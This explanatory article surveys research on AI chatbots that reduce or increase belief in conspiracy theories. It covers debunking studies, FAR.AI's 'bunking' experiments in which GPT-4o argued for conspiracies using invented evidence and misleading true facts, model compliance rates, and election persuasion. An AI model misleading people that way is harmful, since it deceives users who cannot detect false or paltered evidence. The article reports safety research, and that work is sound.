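In the MIT Sloan release, Costello drew what he called a "more mundane" conclusion than the motivational account, saying that "much of the time, people just didn't have the right information." The results show that many believers can respond to evidence and that the response can last. They provide less evidence about why people adopt conspiracy theories, and Costello, Pennycook and Rand accept that needs and motives may be part of the reason.

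Nearly three-quarters of participants still believed their conspiracy theory afterward, though often with less confidence. The motivational account may be right about some of them, or the model's evidence may not have been good enough. The participants were Americans who answer online surveys for money, and the authors note that people active in conspiracy groups might be harder to persuade.

### What makes the conversations work

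*Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) varied the dialogue in eight ways with 1,297 participants to test whether the effect depended on evidence. A defender of the motivational account could instead attribute it mainly to the model's politeness, attention and patience, which might have softened believers used to ridicule. The effect disappeared only when the researchers instructed the model to persuade without presenting any counterevidence. It survived when they told people that the AI was trying to change their minds, when they asked people to debate it, and when the model gave concise answers or offered facts without otherwise trying to persuade. Pennycook said on Mindscape that a less polite version worked about as well as the original, though he thought that politeness might matter outside a paid study, where people are free to leave.

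This also makes it less likely that participants lowered their ratings just to please the researchers. Participants who talked with a model that gave no counterevidence could also tell that it was meant to change their minds, but their belief did not fall.

Another possibility is that people defer to AI because they consider it knowledgeable or impartial. In the 2024 experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more, although the effect also appeared among those with minimal trust. To test this, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert, without saying that the expert was human. Everyone talked to GPT-4o. Among the 955 participants, neither the label nor instructing the model to sound more human made a significant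 difference.

The deception only partly worked. In the expert group, 45% of participants later described their partner in a way that showed they thought it was human, while 21% suspected an AI. Excluding the suspicious participants did not change the result. More people dropped out of the expert group (47.5%) than the AI group (42.7%), but the result also held when the researchers assumed that nobody who dropped out had changed their mind.

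Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 12% in this study, compared with 20% in the original. The conversations had two rounds instead of three, and the participants came from Lucid, a survey company whose respondents tend to be less attentive. The difference in participants may explain much of the gap, because the original team found an effect of 11 points in an extra test on Lucid, close to the 10-point fall here. Boissin and colleagues also tried the method on other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscientific claims, and these fell by only 6%.

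### An independent test

A group at Radboud University in the Netherlands and the University of Erfurt in Germany argued that the original experiments had tested relatively easy cases. The most common topic was the assassination of John F. Kennedy, which happened more than 60 years ago and probably has little effect on most people's lives. For *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026) recruited 554 British and American participants with negative attitudes towards the COVID-19 vaccine. The participants described a conspiracy theory about the pandemic and discussed it with Claude Sonnet 4, an AI model made by Anthropic.

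Among people who knew they were talking to an AI, belief fell by 7.1 points, while it rose by 0.8 points in the control group. About 12% dropped below the midpoint of the scale, roughly half the share in the original experiments. The method worked for an outside team using a different model, but less well. The researchers suggest that beliefs about one's own health are harder to change.

Ballot and colleagues' other finding contradicts Boissin and colleagues. When participants were told that the model was a journalist, a communication student or a trainee social worker, the effect was nearly twice as large, at 13.8 points. Participants also rated the supposed human as more neutral and less threatening than the AI. Ballot and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest that people had become warier of AI by the time of the study, or are especially wary of it on health.

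The comparison has a weakness, however, because the researchers removed 87 people who doubted that their partner was human but had no reason to remove similar people from the AI group. Those who remained may have been more trusting, and so easier to persuade. They resembled the excluded participants in age, education and initial belief, but the researchers did not compare how trusting they were. The two studies disagree about the effect of the label, but neither supports the idea that people changed their minds because they deferred to AI.

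These studies also answer a question the 2024 paper left open, whether models other than GPT-4 Turbo could do the same. Newer models have long since surpassed GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. None of the studies compared models directly, so they cannot show whether a more capable model would change more minds.

### Harder cases and recent events

After the first results, Rand looked for subjects on which the approach would fail. He tried the wealth gap between white and Black families in the United States, which many Republicans do not attribute to structural causes such as the legacy of slavery. Rand told Pioneers of AI that among Republicans who initially rejected these explanations, a conversation with an AI model raised acceptance by 15 to 20 percentage points. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues including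 Costello and Rand, extended the method to some of the oldest conspiracy theories.

If AI models reduce conspiracy beliefs by presenting evidence, they should be less effective against new conspiracy theories, because little evidence is available just after an event. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. They studied 472 people within 11 days of the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 people about a week after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. All of them held conspiratorial views about the event. Some discussed these views with an AI model, some read a list of the known facts, and some talked to the model about something else.

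The debunking dialogue reduced belief by 7.0 points more than the unrelated conversation in the Trump study and 7.5 points more in the Kirk study. The effect was about half as large as in the 2024 experiments, although Rand said on Pioneers of AI that the method had worked "just about as well" on the Trump theories as on classic ones. The dialogue, which applied facts to what each person believed, also reduced belief more than the list of facts did, by 5.6 and 6.5 points.

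When discussing the Trump shooting, the model relied less on evidence and reasoning than it did with older theories, and more often urged caution while little was known, asked questions or recommended credible sources. This complicates the conclusion that counterevidence is essential, since a model can apparently also reduce belief by pointing out how little evidence there is for a theory. The conversations did not raise trust in the official explanation of the shooting, perhaps because there was no clear one yet.

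Two months later, police caught a gunman on Trump's property, and the team surveyed some of the same people about this second incident. Those who had been through the debunking dialogue had about half the odds of believing that only a select few would ever know the truth about it. The team looked for a similar effect after the Kirk study, when a gunman attacked a Mormon church in Michigan. The earlier dialogue made no significant difference to conspiracy beliefs about that attack. Participants did score 3.3 points lower on general conspiracy beliefs, such as the idea that hidden groups control world events, but the confidence interval for that drop ran from 0.1 to 6.6 points.

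## Testing whether AI can also spread false beliefs

When the *Science* paper appeared in 2024, Costello and his co-authors opened a website, DebunkBot, where anyone could have the same kind of conversation. They considered it secondary to the paper, but Costello recalls in American University's *AI DebunkBot Effectively Persuades People from Believing Conspiracy Theories* that The New York Times featured the bot heavily and sent it many visitors. About 65,000 people had tried it by that autumn. In 2025, Rand told Pioneers of AI that it had drawn more than 100,000 visitors with essentially no promotion.

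The site now runs on Google's Gemini instead of GPT-4 Turbo. Bittel reports that teachers have used it in lessons on critical thinking. Costello recommends it for finding one's own blind spots, and Rand suggests practising on it before a Thanksgiving argument with a relative. Journalists also use the name DebunkBot for the chatbots in the experiments. In *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, Uko (2026) still called DebunkBot new in December 2026.

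Rand said that visitors to the site changed their beliefs as much as the paid participants, or more. This suggests that the method can work on unpaid people, but it is weaker evidence than the experiments. Rand's comparison has no control group, so it is unclear how much the visitors' ratings would have changed anyway. People who choose to visit a site called DebunkBot may also be unusually willing to reconsider. Some visitors probably don't hold the belief they type in. For example, a pupil in a critical thinking class, or someone rehearsing for an argument at Thanksgiving, might claim to be certain of a theory they find absurd and then report being less certain afterwards.

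The *Science* paper won the Newcomb Cleveland Prize, which dates from 1923 and goes to the most outstanding paper of the year. Costello, Pennycook and Rand were due to accept it in Phoenix in February 2026.

### Working with FAR.AI

Costello, Pennycook and Rand warned in 2024 that the same technology might persuade people to adopt conspiracy theories, according to MIT Sloan. Their experiments could not show how serious the danger was, because they had used the model only to argue against such theories, and almost all of its claims were accurate.

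Costello studied the danger with FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. Schmidt Sciences funds their project through its Science of Trustworthy AI programme and lists FAR.AI and American University as the institutions involved. The project is meant to assess the risks of deception and disinformation by AI and develop ways to reduce them.

### The bunking experiments

The main result comes from *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine et al., January 2026). The paper reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans and OpenAI's GPT-4o, and uses the term "bunking" for arguing in favour of a conspiracy theory. Three of its eight authors work at FAR.AI.

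Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. An AI model checked that the descriptions expressed real uncertainty, and the researchers kept only people who rated their belief between 25 and 75 on a scale from 0 to 100. They then randomly assigned each person to talk with GPT-4o arguing either for the theory or against it. After sending up to ten messages, the participant rated their belief again.

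The researchers chose uncertain people to make the comparison fair. If the model had argued against a conspiracy theory with believers and for it with sceptics, a difference in the results might have come from the many other differences between the two groups.

| Model | Participants | Change in belief after debunking | Change in belief after bunking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | 1,092 | −12.1 points | +13.7 points |
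| Standard GPT-4o | 814 | −12.9 points | +11.9 points |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate information | 818 | −11.2 points | +4.8 points |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o raised belief in conspiracy theories about as much as it lowered it. The standard model and the version without OpenAI's safeguards showed no detectable difference in how readily they argued for a conspiracy theory or how persuasive they were.

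One participant in the first experiment started with a belief rating of 49 for the theory that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The model immediately endorsed the theory and cited supposed classified documents and laboratory tests. The participant finished with a rating of 99 and wrote that "everyone needs to stand up and help with change".

Debunking and bunking changed beliefs in different ways that the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of people in the debunking group moved by 40 points or more, compared with 8% in the bunking group. Bunking more often produced small shifts, convincing many people that a theory might have some merit, while debunking led a smaller number to give up most of their belief.

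The comparison between the two effects also depends on how much beliefs would have changed without any persuasion. None of these three experiments included a neutral conversation, so the researchers measured change from each participant's starting point. If merely discussing a conspiracy theory raises belief in it by 2 points, the true effects in the first experiment would be 11.7 points for bunking and 14.1 for debunking. Both effects would still be large, but debunking would be slightly stronger instead of slightly weaker.

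### Trust and correction

In the first experiment, participants rated the model that misled them more favorably than the debunking model. They gave its arguments 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking model, and found it more collaborative and informative. They rated the two models as about equally unbiased. Trust in AI rose in both groups, by 0.51 points on a seven-point scale after bunking and 0.37 after debunking.

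The researchers suggest that this happened because participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the debunking model had to challenge their judgement while the bunking model confirmed it. If so, using a misleading chatbot may not teach people to avoid it.

The researchers corrected everyone in the bunking group right after the second rating. They told participants that the AI might have given false information, and another AI model then rebutted the false claims in detail. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 17.7 points, to below its starting level. The correction also more than reversed the effect of standard GPT-4o.

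However, this correction was unusually thorough. The second model had the full transcript of the first conversation and the first model's instructions, and it replied within minutes. Someone misled by a chatbot at home would probably get no such help. Because the correction was immediate, the researchers also couldn't test whether the effect of bunking lasts two months, as the effect of debunking did in 2024.

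### Requiring accurate information

In the third experiment, the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whichever side it took. Debunking worked about as well as before, but bunking lost more than half of its effect.

Part of the reason is that the model did not always follow its instructions. In about 15% of the bunking conversations, it did not open by arguing for the theory. In others that the researchers read, it began by supporting the theory, then argued against it as it introduced accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in the conversations that the researchers classed as non-compliant. But bunking was less effective even when the model complied.

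To check whether the instruction improved accuracy, the team had another AI model with internet access score 95,705 statements from the three experiments between 0 (completely inaccurate) and 100 (completely accurate). With standard GPT-4o, statements averaged 77 for bunking and 89 for debunking. With the instruction, the averages were 90 and 91.

The bunking model could still raise belief with accurate statements by selecting suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Psychologists call this paltering. Costello had described an example in the American University interview, without using the word. During the pandemic, the Chicago Tribune reported that a healthy doctor had died after getting a COVID-19 vaccine. The doctor had died, but probably not because of the vaccine. Costello thought such stories had probably done more harm than outright falsehoods, because many more people saw them.

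Paltering limits what the instruction can achieve and what the accuracy scores can measure. A human or AI fact-checker who checks one statement at a time can pass every sentence of a misleading argument.

### Later models

In July 2026, Costello and colleagues released a larger version of the study, with 3,996 people, four experiments and several models. GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, almost always refused to argue for a conspiracy theory, so the earlier failure of OpenAI's safeguards with GPT-4o does not generalize to all language models. The bunking and debunking groups also wrote different things for social media, which shows that the conversations affected more than their ratings on a scale.

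Other companies' models may not refuse. In February 2026, FAR.AI reported related tests of whether models will try to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never complied, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

### How Costello's public views changed

In 2024, Costello spoke of AI mainly as a remedy for misinformation. "I like using AI as a form of epistemic hygiene," he told American University, comparing it to brushing one's teeth. Someone who heard a strange claim could ask ChatGPT for another perspective without trusting the answer completely. He cited the "bullshit asymmetry principle", the idea that lies are easier to spread than to refute, and hoped that AI would correct the imbalance by refuting them.

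He also mentioned the pessimistic possibility that AI would spread misinformation faster than it could stop it, and said it was "hard to know what will happen".

The bunking paper gives more weight to that possibility. When GPT-4o had no instruction to be truthful, the authors "observed no inherent persuasive advantage for true claims". They concluded that making AI favour the truth may be technically possible but "will require sustained, deliberate design choices". In 2024, Costello stressed what people could gain by consulting a chatbot. The 2026 paper puts more responsibility on the companies that design chatbots, because users may be unable to tell whether a chatbot is meant to mislead them.

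His view of people changed less. He told Bittel that the prize-winning results gave "cause for optimism" about people's willingness to revise their beliefs when they hear good arguments. The bunking experiments are consistent with this, but they also show that people who respond to evidence will sometimes respond to evidence that someone has invented or taken out of context.

### Elections

Costello also extended the work to politics. He co-wrote *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, December 2025). Before the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the team randomly assigned people to talk with an AI model that argued for one of the two leading candidates.

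The conversations changed people's candidate preferences more than traditional video advertisements usually do. In the United States, a model arguing for Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's supporters towards him, and a model arguing for Harris moved Trump's supporters towards her, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*.

Accuracy was a problem here too. Nature Asia (2025) quotes a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warn that AI can spread "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful". The instruction in the third bunking experiment therefore looks like a less dependable safeguard, at least in politics.

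AI dialogues can also correct political falsehoods. In *Dialogues on Democracy*, Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026) studied 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. In some conversations the model tailored information to the person's claim, and in others it also appealed to their values. Both kinds reduced confidence in the claim more than an unrelated conversation or a plain statement that the claim was wrong, and their effects did not differ significantly. Confidence fell most among those who had been surest of the fraud, although their higher starting point also left more room for a drop.

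### AI against expert persuaders

None of these studies shows whether AI persuades better than a skilled human. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a study Costello did not work on. Most participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it in writing with a human or an AI model.

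The human persuaders included ordinary survey workers, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional fundraisers and 56 elite debaters. The researchers paid the debaters, four of whom were world champions, to prepare. The debaters shifted opinion by 8.3 points compared with an unrelated conversation, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI beat the fundraisers by 5.9 points and the ordinary survey workers by 8.2.

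The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters about eight hours with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. Their results did not improve significantly. The gap closed only when the researchers made the AI's replies shorter and slower. It normally wrote about 294 words per reply in under a second. When it had to write about 55 words and take about 92 seconds, it did no better than the coached debaters.

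The likely reason is the amount of information. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted one about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

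These results support Costello's view that AI persuades by supplying evidence, but they also suggest that false evidence can persuade. In the third bunking experiment, requiring the model to be accurate weakened its case for conspiracy theories. This apparent conflict may arise because fewer true facts support a false theory, which leaves an accurate model with less evidence to present.

### Persuasion outside paid studies

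Critics of this research object that people in ordinary life rarely meet the conditions of these experiments, in which paid participants read long replies and stay to the end. Hackenburg and colleagues accept that their conversations, which typically lasted 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce elsewhere. The UK AI Security Institute, where several of them work, likewise says that AI has been shown to persuade people under controlled conditions, but that its effects in the real world are uncertain.

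Getting people to start a conversation may be the greatest obstacle. 虎嗅网's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a *Science* news feature, reports that only 73 of 8,000 people, less than 1%, were willing to discuss politics with an AI. If 1% of voters had a conversation that moved them by 10 points, the average shift across all voters would be 0.1 points, half the effect of an advertisement that moved everyone by 0.2 points.

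Participants in the voter study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear whether the effects would occur in a real campaign, according to Nature Asia. The study could understate the effects, because people who expect persuasion may be more guarded than those who come across it unawares. It could also overstate them, because the participants had agreed to listen.

A change in belief may not change what people do. In the study of Charlie Kirk's killing, Costello and colleagues found that debunking lowered conspiracy belief but did not affect support for political violence. However, support was already very low, so it had little room to fall.

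Hackenburg and colleagues did find an effect on behaviour. They let participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated conversation, talking to the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. Participants gave real money, but they did so in a paid study.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted participants in the policy experiments again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give. In Costello's 2024 experiments the effect did not fade significantly, but they followed participants for only two months and dealt with conspiracy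 theories instead of policy.

On the other side of the dispute, Hackenburg and colleagues point out that hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A company that wanted to influence its users would not have to recruit them for a debate. Since a single conversation has little effect months later, the researchers suggest that AI's influence may depend on how often people talk to it.
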